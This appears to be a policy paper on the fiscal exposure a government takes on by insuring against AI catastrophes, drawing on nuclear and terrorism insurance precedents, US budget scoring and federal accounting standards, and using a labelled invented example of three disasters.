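# Fiscal exposure and credibility of a state insuring against AI catastrophe

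## What a state promises when it insures against AI catastrophe

A state that insures against AI catastrophe agrees to pay some or all of the losses from a disaster that an AI system causes, if those losses exceed what the system's developer and its insurers can pay. The state need not spend anything when it agrees. It takes on a contingent liability, an obligation to pay only if an uncertain event happens. Governments already carry many obligations of this kind, including those for bank deposits, nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks. The usual proposal for AI is an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses or legal liabilities, in this case those of the company that built the system.

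The state may never have to pay such a debt. If it does, the debt may exceed its fiscal capacity, which is the most it can raise for a purpose by taxing, borrowing and creating money without defaulting or causing runaway inflation.

### Why private money falls short

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed the registration statement for its initial public offering (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The company told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It added that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all (National Law Review).

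Companies going public tend to list every risk they can think of, so a warning like this deserves some discount, but people who sell AI insurance give much the same account. According to a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, republished by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers up to $50 million. Covering a $100 billion loss would take 2,000 policies of that size. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the biggest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that nobody sells it. Insurers who specialize in AI estimate those companies' potential liabilities at tens if not hundreds of billions of dollars.

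Ordinary business policies may cover some AI losses without mentioning them, but insurers are preparing to withdraw that coverage. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

AI losses are hard to insure partly because they may arrive together. An insurer can promise far more than it holds because few of its customers claim in the same year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. A defect in one company's model could therefore produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms through which AI could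 cause losses to accumulate across several lines of insurance. Trout and colleagues still think that private markets could absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, with strain. That figure is a rough guess at what the whole industry could bear, so it isn't comparable to the $50 million limit on a single product today.

For losses in the trillions, every AI developer is what lawyers call "judgment-proof", meaning that its assets could not cover what a court might order it to pay. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has about $131 billion on hand, according to the blogger thezvi's reading of its filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. On paper that would pay for a $100 billion disaster, so the common claim that developers are too poor to pay is less obvious than it was a few years ago. But the same reading puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly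 $800 billion, and a company whose product had just caused a catastrophe could not count on the revenue to meet them. Its expected stock-market value of more than $1 trillion would not help much either, because that value depends on customers continuing to adopt the technology.

### How large the losses could be

The most widely usable figure comes from Trout and colleagues, who wrote in July 2026 that a disaster with only about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, reduce US GDP by several trillion dollars over five years. They come from insurers, universities and AI companies, and the corresponding author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that stands to gain from a larger market for AI cover.

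They based the number on an analogy with cyber disasters, not on a model of AI losses. They cite two stress tests of hypothetical cyber disasters that the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies produced in 2014 and 2015. The later one, produced with Lloyd's of London, was about an attack on the US power grid. They argue that if AI catastrophes resemble cyber ones, there are many plausible scenarios in which the "5-year GDP at risk" reaches the trillions for North America and Europe. This measure is the cumulative shortfall in output over five years against a baseline forecast.

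The proposed mechanism is modelled on what happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers had covered terrorism without pricing it, then rushed to exclude it. Bank loans required insurance that borrowers could no longer buy, so construction projects stopped, and airlines could not fly until the government stepped in. On this account, insurers would drop AI risks after an AI disaster, companies would stop using the technology, and investors would pull out.

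The 2001 attacks support the mechanism better than they support the size of the loss in Trout and colleagues' AI scenario. They put the total cost of the attacks at some $150 billion in 2026 dollars, less than three times the direct loss of $14 billion from deaths and $42 billion in property. Their AI scenario needs a multiple of twenty or more, which rests on hypothetical cyber exercises. They expect AI to be worse because a collapse of confidence would have further to spread. By some estimates, AI investment supplied over one percentage point of US growth in 2025, and the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's return since ChatGPT appeared. This is a reasonable argument for a bigger multiple, but it doesn't establish how much bigger.

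Direct damage could also exceed $100 billion. As a comparison for an AI-assisted biological attack, the same paper cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone.

Direct damage and lost GDP also cost the state money in different ways. People whose property burns or whose relatives die have claims that an indemnity could pay. A restaurant that loses customers in the resulting recession usually has nobody to sue, but its losses still lower tax receipts and lead to demands for relief. An indemnity for $100 billion of claims could therefore be the smaller part of what the disaster costs the government.

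### Stacking the layers

Most proposals arrange compensation in tiers, each of which pays only after the tier below it is exhausted, and few ask the state to pay from the first dollar. The model is the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on compensation for accidents at commercial nuclear plants. Trout and colleagues, citing a 2021 report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, write that ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident and the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion. They describe the government as the third tier, although the statute sets no amount above the industry's share and leaves Congress to decide on further compensation.

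In an AI version, the developer would bear the first losses itself and carry private insurance above that. An industry pool would cover the next layer. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, in which the frontier AI companies would put their money at risk for one another, enforce standards and review each other's incidents. The state would cover losses above the pool's layer.

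The order matters because whoever loses money first has the strongest reason to prevent the accident. It also caps private insurers' losses at a known amount, without which many would not offer cover. Trout and colleagues add that a government which commits itself in advance can ask for something in return, such as premiums, security requirements or disclosure. They report that Price-Anderson has brought the government a modest net profit so far. The federal backstop for terrorism insurance, which they call a straight subsidy, has less to recommend it because there is some evidence that it made policyholders less careful.

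Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that developers should be strictly liable, meaning that victims need not prove fault, but only up to a ceiling, which is the maximum that a liable party, fund or state must pay for one event. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a ceiling set well above its likely assets, together with compulsory insurance, would make it pay more than it does now. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a ceiling, and that a ceiling far above, say, $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. Trout offers the $200 billion as an example and does not derive it. The argument against a higher ceiling is also open to challenge, since a developer that trains fewer dangerous models because it faces the full cost is doing what liability law is supposed to make it do.

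In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government program for risks that no private insurer can carry. Every developer that trains a model above a set threshold of computing power would pay an indemnity fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a regular survey how likely they are. The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays most for answers that turn out to be more common than the other respondents predicted, so honesty is the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest. The fee is meant to fall when a developer makes its systems safer, unlike the nuclear indemnity fee, which depended only on a plant's maximum power output. Trout would spend the fees on safety research, with public money matching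 developers' own contributions. That may well reduce the risk, but fees spent on research do not build up a reserve, so compensation for victims would have to come from the general budget. Trout sets no maximum for the state's payments, and concedes in a footnote that governments could not pay after an existential disaster either.

### What the United States has promised so far

States promise very little, at least in writing, about covering losses from an AI catastrophe. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026 that some industry officials wanted the US federal government to provide a liability backstop, so one was probably not in force. It is harder to rule out that a member of Congress has introduced such a measure. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* described the competing AI proposals in Congress that month as unlikely to advance soon, and liability for frontier AI as unresolved.

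In October, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and predicted conflict over who would pay. By mid-November, however, officials on the president's AI task force were recommending lighter liability to encourage disclosure, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). Easing liability reduces what a developer owes, whereas an indemnity uses public money to pay it. A government could hold developers fully liable up to a ceiling and still pay above it, so the opposition to a "liability shield" that Mondaq found in government and industry does not amount to an official refusal of a backstop.

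The treasury is exposed even without a written promise. A contingent liability is explicit if a law or contract creates it, and implicit if people merely expect the state to pay. Trout argues, in the proposal for a government program, that no government can credibly commit to letting a critical industry fail or leaving disaster victims without relief. If so, the United States already has an implicit liability for AI catastrophe, of unknown size, for which it collects no premium. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses the term "charity hazard" for the way the prospect of a bailout limits what people can lose and so weakens their reason to take care.

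The best argument for putting the promise in writing is that the state can then charge for it and attach conditions. This argument is not decisive, because a written indemnity also gives people a right to money they had only hoped for, and it may draw more investment into the activity that creates the risk.

### Three promises and an invented example

The term "government backstop" covers promises that place very different obligations on the state. Under an unlimited indemnity, the state owes the whole loss. Under a capped indemnity, it owes the loss up to the cap. A promise to "consider" further help obliges the legislature to take up the question after the disaster, but the state owes nothing further unless the legislature approves it.

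An invented example, which later sections also use, shows how far apart these are. A state with a GDP of $30 trillion, about that of the United States, and a public debt of $30 trillion faces three possible AI disasters. Event A would cause $100 billion of losses and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year. Event B would cause $3 trillion of losses, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and event C would cause $45 trillion, with a chance of 1 in 10,000. These probabilities are not estimates and serve only to make the arithmetic possible. The losses include only those the promise would cover and exclude any recession that follows. For illustration, the table takes Trout's $200 billion figure and applies it as a ceiling on the state's own payment.

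| | Event A | Event B | Event C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | $100 billion | $3 trillion | $45 trillion |
| Loss as a share of GDP | 0.3% | 10% | 150% |
| Chance in any year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| State owes under an unlimited indemnity | $100 billion | $3 trillion | $45 trillion |
| State owes with a $200 billion ceiling | $100 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| State owes after promising to "consider" help | Nothing until the legislature votes | Nothing until the legislature votes | Nothing until the legislature votes |

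For simplicity, the table shows the state paying the whole loss. Private tiers as large as Price-Anderson's, about $13.5 billion in total, would cut the state's bill by roughly a seventh for event A and by less than 0.5% for event B.

With the ceiling, victims of event A recover their full losses, victims of event B about seven cents on the dollar, and victims of event C less than half a cent. Few governments could refuse to pay more after event B, so the $2.8 trillion above the ceiling would become an implicit liability as soon as claims reached the ceiling. Under the unlimited indemnity, victims of event C have a legal right to a sum equal to a year and a half of the country's output.

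## How budgets score a promise to pay for a rare disaster

A score is the official estimate of a bill's effect on the budget. The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) produces most of these estimates for the US Congress. Pay-as-you-go rules are supposed to make Congress offset any bill that would raise the deficit, so sponsors have good reason to want a low score. An unlimited indemnity, a capped indemnity and a promise to "consider" help would receive very different scores, and Congress could learn little from a low score about how much the government might someday have to pay.

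### From a bill to a number

CBO starts from a baseline, its projection of spending and revenue under current law. A bill's score is the difference it would make to that projection. The federal terrorism insurance program is an example. Congress created it with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002, let it expire at the end of 2014 and revived it in 2015. In *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk*, published during the lapse, CBO explained that the expiry did not change its projections, because it had always assumed the program would end on the date in the statute. A bill to extend the program therefore counted as a new commitment, even though the program was twelve years old.

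CBO then calculates the expected cost by multiplying each possible payout by its probability and adding the results. For terrorism, this includes the large chance that a given year brings no losses. CBO estimated that an extended program would cover about $2.1 billion in expected losses for 2015, an average over many years with little or no loss and a few with very large losses.

The headline score covers ten years, and for insurance it uses a cash measure, which counts money when it is paid. An accrual measure would count the cost when the government makes the commitment. Insurance claims can take years to settle, so the score leaves out some of the cost of a disaster late in the decade.

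The table shows each payout multiplied by its annual probability for the invented state from the first section. It includes a $100 billion ceiling as well as the $200 billion one from the earlier example.

| Promise | Event A | Event B | Event C | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited indemnity | $1 billion | $3 billion | $4.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| $200 billion ceiling | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.02 billion | $1.22 billion |
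| $100 billion ceiling | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.01 billion | $1.11 billion |
| Promise to "consider" help | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Event C has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year, but it accounts for over half of the expected cost of unlimited cover, and the state could not make the payout. Lowering the ceiling from $200 billion to $100 billion saves only an expected $110 million a year, but if event B or C happened, the victims would receive $100 billion less.

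Unlimited cover has an expected cost of $85 billion over ten years, ignoring growth and interest. If the state paid claims in five equal annual instalments, starting in the year of the disaster, about $68 billion of that would fall within the ten years and $17 billion after them. The state would never pay $85 billion itself. It has roughly an 89% chance of paying nothing during the decade, and if one of the events happens, the bill is at least $100 billion.

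### Nuclear accidents, scored at nothing

The zeros in the last row follow CBO's treatment of the Price-Anderson Act. CBO's *H.R. 2983 Price-Anderson Reauthorization Act of 2001* (2001) estimates the budget effect of a bill to renew the nuclear liability scheme until August 2017. CBO concluded that renewal would not affect the federal budget, mainly because the government could not pay for an accident without a further law. CBO mentioned that damage above the roughly $10 billion covered by the scheme could be paid for through more charges on the nuclear industry or an appropriation, which is legal authority from the legislature to spend public money. The estimate did include $3 million over five years for new safety rules and inspectors, but it gave no amount for the cost of a meltdown.

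The same bill also raised the level of a firmer promise, the Department of Energy's indemnity for contractors at its nuclear sites, from slightly more than $9 billion to $10 billion. The department reimburses these contractors for property damage and liability claims, and had paid $108 million over the previous 13 years. CBO added nothing to the bill's score for the increase because it thought the change was unlikely to affect what the government owed, given that the department already reimbursed its contractors.

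CBO has a good reason for following the statute. If it tried to predict what a future Congress would do after a meltdown, every score would depend on a political forecast and be hard to defend. But drafters can easily use this convention to remove a cost from the score. If they replace an unlimited AI indemnity with a duty to consider compensation, the scored cost falls from $8.5 billion a year to zero, while the public pressure to pay after event B stays much the same.

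Following the statute can also make a written promise look too expensive. CBO would compare an AI indemnity with a baseline in which the government pays victims nothing. If the state would have paid half of the losses anyway, the indemnity adds only $4.25 billion a year to its expected costs, and the rest was already an implicit liability. CBO recognized this problem in its work on terrorism. It expected that without the federal program, taxpayers would still lose money through tax deductions for uninsured losses and would face demands for aid after an attack, but it left any effect on disaster relief out of its estimate.

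### Terrorism reinsurance, scored at a profit

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) obliges the government to pay, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates an expected cost for it. The program requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover, and the government reimburses part of their losses if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism. The government charges no premium in advance. Under the terms CBO analyzed in 2014, each insurer first paid a deductible equal to 20% of its relevant premiums from the previous year, then a percentage of its losses above the deductible. The program covered total losses up to $100 billion, and anything above that was uninsured.

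After an attack, the Treasury has to recover money through a tax on commercial property and casualty policyholders, including those who never bought terrorism cover. In December 2014, Congress came close to extending the terrorism insurance program with a bill, S. 2244. Under that bill, the tax would have been 140% of the difference between insured losses, counted up to an "industry retention amount," and what insurers had already paid through deductibles and copayments. The retention amount would have risen to $37.5 billion by the fifth year.

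Two invented attacks show what this formula does:

- An attack causes $20 billion of insured losses, of which insurers pay $12 billion and the government $8 billion. The tax raises 140% of $8 billion, or $11.2 billion, and the government comes out $3.2 billion ahead.
- An attack causes $100 billion of losses, of which insurers pay $45 billion and the government $55 billion. The insurers have already paid more than the $37.5 billion retention amount, so the compulsory tax is zero. The Treasury may choose to recover more, but CBO did not expect it to.

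The government therefore makes money on moderate attacks and loses it on enormous ones. Because CBO considers the enormous ones very unlikely, the average result can be a saving. CBO estimated that S. 2244 would raise spending by $3.0 billion and net revenue by $3.5 billion over ten years, reducing the deficit by $450 million after rounding.

That saving depended heavily on details that had little to do with terrorism. CBO expected another $330 million of spending after the ten-year window, which would have cut the saving to about $120 million over all years. With a tax that recovered 100% of outlays instead of 140%, the bill would have cost about $900 million. CBO also estimated a version that kept the 140% rate but gave the Treasury ten years after each attack to collect, instead of requiring all the money by 2024. This change turned the ten-year saving of $450 million into a cost of about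 $550 million, even though the total over all years barely changed.

The 2024 deadline coincided with the end of the scoring window. The current renewal bill would move the last collection date from 2029 to 2036, and a ten-year window starting in fiscal 2027 also ends in 2036. The drafters probably chose these dates with the score in mind.

Earlier extensions did not score as well. According to Insurance Journal (2006), CBO estimated that the 2005 extension would cost $1.5 billion over ten years, and warned that nobody could reliably predict the damage in any given year. CBO put the net cost of the 2007 extension at about $1 billion, on spending of $7.7 billion. CBO (2014) estimated that a House committee's June 2014 bill would raise deficits by about $500 million. Its estimates of expected losses had fallen since 2007, in line with those of some commercial modelers. The reduction may well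 have been right, but it wasn't based on claims, because there had been none.

### Large losses and later Congresses

*Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget*, a working paper by two CBO economists (Beider and Torregrosa, 2020), found that the program still saves money on an expected-value basis, mainly because the tax would more than recover what the government pays out unless an attack were exceptionally large. The government bears the risk of those exceptional attacks, and it could also lose money if Congress responded to an attack by changing the law so that the Treasury no longer collected the tax as planned. A journal article on the same subject, *The Federal Government as Insurer of Last Resort for Terrorism Risk* (Beider and Torregrosa, 2020), states that the saving depends on the government imposing the taxes specified in current law.

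Congress could plausibly cancel the tax. In its earlier analysis, CBO thought policymakers might hesitate to tax every commercial policyholder after a very large attack, especially in a weak economy.

CBO follows current law for both the nuclear and terrorism programs. It doesn't count the possibility that a later Congress votes to pay under Price-Anderson or to cancel the tax under TRIA. Either vote would cost the government money.

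The terrorism program also excludes many of the worst disasters. It covers only losses that the underlying insurance policies cover, and those policies typically exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks and often exclude cyber risks. Workers' compensation is the main exception, because nearly all states require it to cover every cause of injury. An AI indemnity would exist largely to cover the kinds of disaster that TRIA mostly excludes, so TRIA's low scores are a poor guide to what the indemnity would cost.

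Suppose a legislature nevertheless copied the 140% tax for unlimited AI cover, without a retention amount. An analyst who took the statute literally would count $11.9 billion a year in expected tax revenue against $8.5 billion in expected payouts, a saving of $3.4 billion a year. That estimate assumes the government could collect the full tax after any event. After event A, it would need to raise $140 billion, which a large industry might manage over several years. After event B, it would need $4.2 trillion from companies and customers whose revenue had just collapsed. Event C would require $63 trillion, more than twice the country's annual output.

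### The 2026 renewal

The terrorism program will expire at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it. The House Financial Services Committee approved a renewal bill, H.R. 7128, by 51 votes to 2 in January 2026. The committee's March report, *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), states that the committee had asked CBO for a cost estimate but had not received one. The committee also rejected, by 49 votes to 2, an amendment that would have cut the government's share of losses to 70% and ordered a study of an annual fee for insurers.

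According to a one-line estimate published in the Congressional Record (2026) on 29 June, the day of the House vote, the bill would increase both direct spending (spending that does not need an annual appropriation) and revenue by several billion dollars, and reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion. The House passed the bill by 373 votes to 15 (ABA Banking Journal, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). The bill would extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program through 2034 and, from 2029, raise the minimum loss for certifying an attack from $5 million to $10 million.

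The Senate passed its own extension to 2034, S. 4395, by unanimous consent on 28 September. The House and Senate bills differ on key thresholds (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*), so Congress must either find a compromise or adopt one of them (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two chambers had apparently not agreed on a final version by early December. No secretary has ever certified an attack under the program, so the payments and the tax remain untested.

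### Loan guarantees and the price of risk

The budget treats loan guarantees differently. A guarantee used to look free in the year an agency issued it, because the government paid nothing until a borrower defaulted. The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 put guarantees on an accrual basis, so agencies now estimate the payments they expect over the life of each guarantee, subtract fees and recoveries, and convert the result into today's money using Treasury interest rates. The budget records this cost at the start, when Congress and the agency can still decide against the guarantee.

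The Act left federal insurance on a cash basis, largely because insurance losses are harder to estimate than losses on loan guarantees. A loan guarantee has a fixed principal, a repayment schedule and a borrower whose credit rating gives some idea of the chance of default. The government's liability also can't exceed the debt it guarantees. CBO's *Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* cites this limit, along with the low probability of an accident, to explain why reactor accidents have little effect on the cost of guaranteeing a plant's debt. An unlimited indemnity for harm to the public would not give the government that protection.

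Even accrual costs under the Act are probably too low, because they omit a charge for risk. Borrowers tend to default when the economy is doing badly, and losing a dollar then hurts taxpayers more than losing one in a boom. A fair-value estimate includes this charge, so it approximates the price a private guarantor would charge. For nuclear construction loans rated between A and BB, with 55% recovered after a default, CBO put the cost at 1% to 6% of the principal under the Act's rules and 9% to 21% at fair value.

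The risk charge could be large because AI catastrophes would cause bad times as well as happen in them. Suppose taxpayers value a dollar lost after event B at $1.50 and a dollar lost after event C at $3. Unlimited cover then costs $1 billion for event A, $4.5 billion for event B and $13.5 billion for event C. The total is $19 billion a year, more than double the plain expected cost. These weights are invented, but any weights that rise with the size of the disaster will increase event C's share of the total.

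Analysts could not estimate the real weights for AI as CBO did for nuclear loans. CBO could use credit ratings and market interest rates, but nobody sells AI catastrophe cover in the amounts a state would promise. CBO's terrorism work describes a partial remedy, in which a government buys private reinsurance for some of its own cover and sees what the market charges, as Australia does for terrorism. A state might learn the price of a first layer of AI risk this way, but probably not much about event C. The purchase would also reduce the state's exposure but make the program look more expensive in its budget score. CBO explains in a separate study of risk sharing that passing on insurance risk raises expected budget costs, because the government has to pay market prices to do it.

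Fees may also fail to cover the government's cost if developers can choose whether to join. The nuclear loan program charged a fee meant to cover its estimated cost, but borrowers knew more about their own projects than the department did. CBO expected them to turn down guarantees that seemed overpriced and accept the cheap ones, leaving the government with more of the loans it had undercharged for. Trout's compulsory fee for AI developers would largely avoid this problem, but Trout intends to spend the money on safety research, which would cancel the fee's benefit in the budget score.

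### Promises outside the budget

In *Fiscal Exposures* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, identified 148 activities that transfer risk or losses to the government. Only five were federal insurance programs, and 33 were loan guarantee programs. The largest group, 95 activities, was other arrangements for compensating losses or providing benefits to people outside the federal workforce. GAO cautioned that different criteria would give a different count.

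The indemnity for commercial space launches may be the closest precedent on the list for an AI indemnity. In 2017 it exposed the government to a potential liability of up to $3.1 billion per licensed launch, and the budget had never included it. GAO gave it as an example of payments that the law does not require but that people may expect because of the government's policies or past practice. The separate standards for government accounts, discussed in the next section, cover some exposures that the budget omits.

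GAO's *Budget Issues* (1997) proposed "risk-assumed" estimates, which measure the loss the government should expect from the cover it has extended, after allowing for premiums. Agencies would first publish these estimates beside the cash figures, with their models and data open to outside review, and Congress would check whether they were reliable before the estimates went into the budget. H.R. 853, introduced in 1999, followed this plan, but the House voted it down in May 2000. GAO recommended in 2007, and again in 2013, that Congress consider using more accrual-based information in budget documents, but Congress had not acted on that advice when GAO published its 2019 count.

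### Accrual scoring when the probabilities are guesses

Accrual scoring of an AI indemnity would count expected payments when the state made the promise, including the $17 billion that fell outside the ten-year window. Drafters would then gain less by adjusting a tax deadline. Accrual scoring would still not record a promise to "consider" help, because such a promise creates no obligation.

It would also need probabilities, and GAO's plan to test the estimates first would not work well for catastrophes. Crop and flood insurers see claims every year and can compare them with their forecasts. If event B has a 1 in 1,000 annual chance, the state has a 99% chance of seeing none in a decade, and if the true chance is 1 in 100, it still has a 90% chance of seeing none. Ten years without the event would therefore barely help anyone tell which estimate was right, even though the expected cost under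 one is ten times that under the other.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on whether the promise has a ceiling. If the annual chance of event C is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected cost of unlimited cover rises from $8.5 billion to $49 billion a year. If it is 1 in 100,000, the cost falls to $4.45 billion. Nobody has evidence good enough to choose between these figures. With a $100 billion ceiling, the expected cost ranges only from $1.10 billion to $1.20 billion a year across the same guesses.

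Most of the capped promise's cost comes from event A, and misjudging the probability of that event still matters. If its chance is 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 100, the capped promise costs $5.11 billion a year. But analysts could learn something about disasters of that size from smaller incidents, near misses and the prices that private insurers charge for the layers below. An accrual score for a capped indemnity would therefore be rough but useful, and its errors would shrink as evidence accumulated.

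For unlimited cover, a single figure would mostly reflect a guess about event C. A budget office could instead publish a range and the maximum the state might owe. GAO's $3.1 billion for a space launch is such a maximum, and calculating it requires no probabilities. For the AI indemnity with a ceiling, the maximum is $100 billion per event. Without a ceiling, the office would have to report that there is no maximum.

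## How government accounts report contingent liabilities

A budget office estimates the cost of a promise before the legislature votes on it. The government's accountants then decide every year whether to report the promise on the balance sheet, in the notes to the accounts, or not at all. Most standards would keep an AI indemnity off the balance sheet until a disaster had happened.

### Probable, possible and remote losses

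The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB) writes the accounting rules for the US government. Its *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 5* (SFFAS 5, 1995) requires an agency to record a contingent liability on its balance sheet if a past event or transaction created the exposure, a payment is probable, and the agency can estimate the amount. "Probable" means more likely than not, except in lawsuits, where it means "likely", because the board thought "more likely than not" implied too much precision for predicting the outcome of litigation.

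If a loss is less than probable but more than remote, the agency describes it in a note. It gives an amount or a range, or explains that it cannot make an estimate. If the chance is only "slight", the loss counts as remote and the agency need not report it.

The invented state's three AI disasters have a combined chance of about 1.1% in any year. FASAB doesn't define "slight" as a percentage, but few accountants would consider 1.1% more than slight. They might be less sure about a ten-year indemnity, which has roughly an 11% chance of producing a claim. The size of the loss doesn't affect this classification, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of owing $45 trillion can go unreported, while a $1 billion lawsuit that the government expects to lose goes on the balance sheet.

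The general rule can also understate a loss that has already happened. When an agency has a range of estimates and no figure in it is better than the others, it records the lowest and discloses the range. If claims after an AI disaster could total anywhere from $100 billion to $3 trillion, the balance sheet would show $100 billion.

### Why charging a premium matters

FASAB's *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 51* (2017), or SFFAS 51, sets separate rules for insurance. The rules cover programs legally authorized to compensate a designated group for losses from an adverse event, and the accounting treatment depends on whether the program collects premiums.

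A program with any premium income must estimate the claims for the rest of the period it has agreed to cover, subtract the premiums for that period, and record any shortfall as a liability. Suppose the invented state sells a year of unlimited AI cover for $2 billion on the last day of its financial year and expects to pay $8.5 billion in claims. It records a liability of $6.5 billion for the shortfall and another of $2 billion for the premium it has not yet earned.

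A program without premiums records only claims from events that have already occurred. If the state gave the same cover away, its balance sheet would therefore show nothing before a catastrophe, whereas the state would report a loss if it charged too little. The terrorism program's tax on policyholders after an attack wouldn't count as a premium, because FASAB treats compulsory surcharges and excise taxes as revenue the government demands, not revenue it earns by providing cover. Trout's compulsory fee on training runs might be classified either way.

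The board also debated whether agencies should use the expected value or the most likely amount. According to the project history in FASAB's *Insurance Programs*, under a 2015 draft agencies would have started with expected value and used the most likely amount only if expected value was not feasible or appropriate. One member preferred the reverse order. The choice may matter little for crop insurance, but for AI cover the most likely payment in any year is zero, so using the most likely amount would have removed the $6.5 billion shortfall. The final standard allows any method that aims at a reasonable estimate of expected cash flow. Auditors and accounting associations had objected to the draft's approach to estimating future claims, and auditors would find it harder to check a figure based mostly on guesses about event C.

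SFFAS 51 excludes indemnities for damage that contractors cause while working for a federal agency. FASAB regards these indemnities as part of the agency's cost of doing business. If the Pentagon indemnified a developer for a military model, it would instead apply the likelihood test in SFFAS 5. If the government insured the same developer's commercial model for a premium, an expected loss could appear on the government's balance sheet from the first day.

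The date of a disaster also affects how its claims are reported. The federal financial year ends on 30 September, so claims from a disaster on 20 September belong in that year's accounts, while a disaster on 20 October may only need a note. If losses result from a series of events, the series has to finish before the year ends for the program to record the claims. If a faulty model spread damage through many companies over several months, the damage could easily continue past 30 September.

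### When Congress chooses to help

FASAB has a separate category, "government-acknowledged events", for disasters that cost the government money because it decides to respond. Its example is a tornado that damages a town, after which Congress provides relief. The government records a liability only once Congress has authorized or appropriated the money and either a payment is due or someone has delivered the goods or services. These events can't be contingent liabilities under SFFAS 5, however likely Congress is to act.

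A promise to "consider" help would therefore stay off the balance sheet even after event B. With a $200 billion ceiling, the state would record that amount once the disaster had happened and it could estimate the claims. The other $2.8 trillion would appear only as Congress approved more money and payments became due, perhaps years after investors started treating it as government debt.

### Nuclear and terrorism exposure in the latest US accounts

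The balance sheet in the latest Financial Report of the United States Government, for the year to September 2025, includes $99.2 billion for insurance and guarantee programs, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Note 16. Insurance and Guarantee Program Liabilities* (2026). About three-quarters of that is for a program that insures private pensions. GAO could not give an audit opinion on the consolidated statements, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Find Out More* page, so all these figures should be read with some caution.

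The U.S. Treasury's *Note 21. Contingencies* (2026) covers the terrorism insurance program in a short paragraph that gives the program's purpose and expiry date and reports that there were no claims. It gives no figure for exposure, although the program's $100 billion limit on total losses would have been an upper bound. One possible reason is that SFFAS 51 does not require agencies to disclose total cover for programs without premiums, though it does require the total in the government-wide report.

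The same note has no entry for a nuclear accident and doesn't mention the Price-Anderson Act. The large nuclear liability in the accounts is for waste. The Department of Energy signed contracts with utilities to start removing their spent fuel by 31 January 1998, had nowhere to put it, and has been losing lawsuits ever since. The department's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) estimates the remaining cost at between $38.6 billion and $44.3 billion, on top of $12.2 billion already paid. The department records the low end. This liability meets every test in SFFAS 5 because the government has broken its contracts, expects to pay, and can base its estimate on past settlements.

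The department's note on contingencies lists specific lawsuits against its contractors over alleged exposure to radioactive or toxic substances, including claims of $1.1 billion at Brookhaven in New York. The department expects any award to be far smaller. The note does not list the department's general promise to indemnify its contractors for an accident, presumably because the chance of one is remote.

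Government accounts do list other unlikely payments, at their maximum amount. The U.S. Treasury's *Note 20. Commitments* (2026) lists up to $254.1 billion that the government could still have to provide to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It also lists $134.7 billion that development banks could demand from the United States if they ran short of money. None of these banks has ever made such a demand, and the Treasury expects none. A similar table could include an AI indemnity with a $200 billion ceiling without anyone having to estimate its probability.

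### International standards

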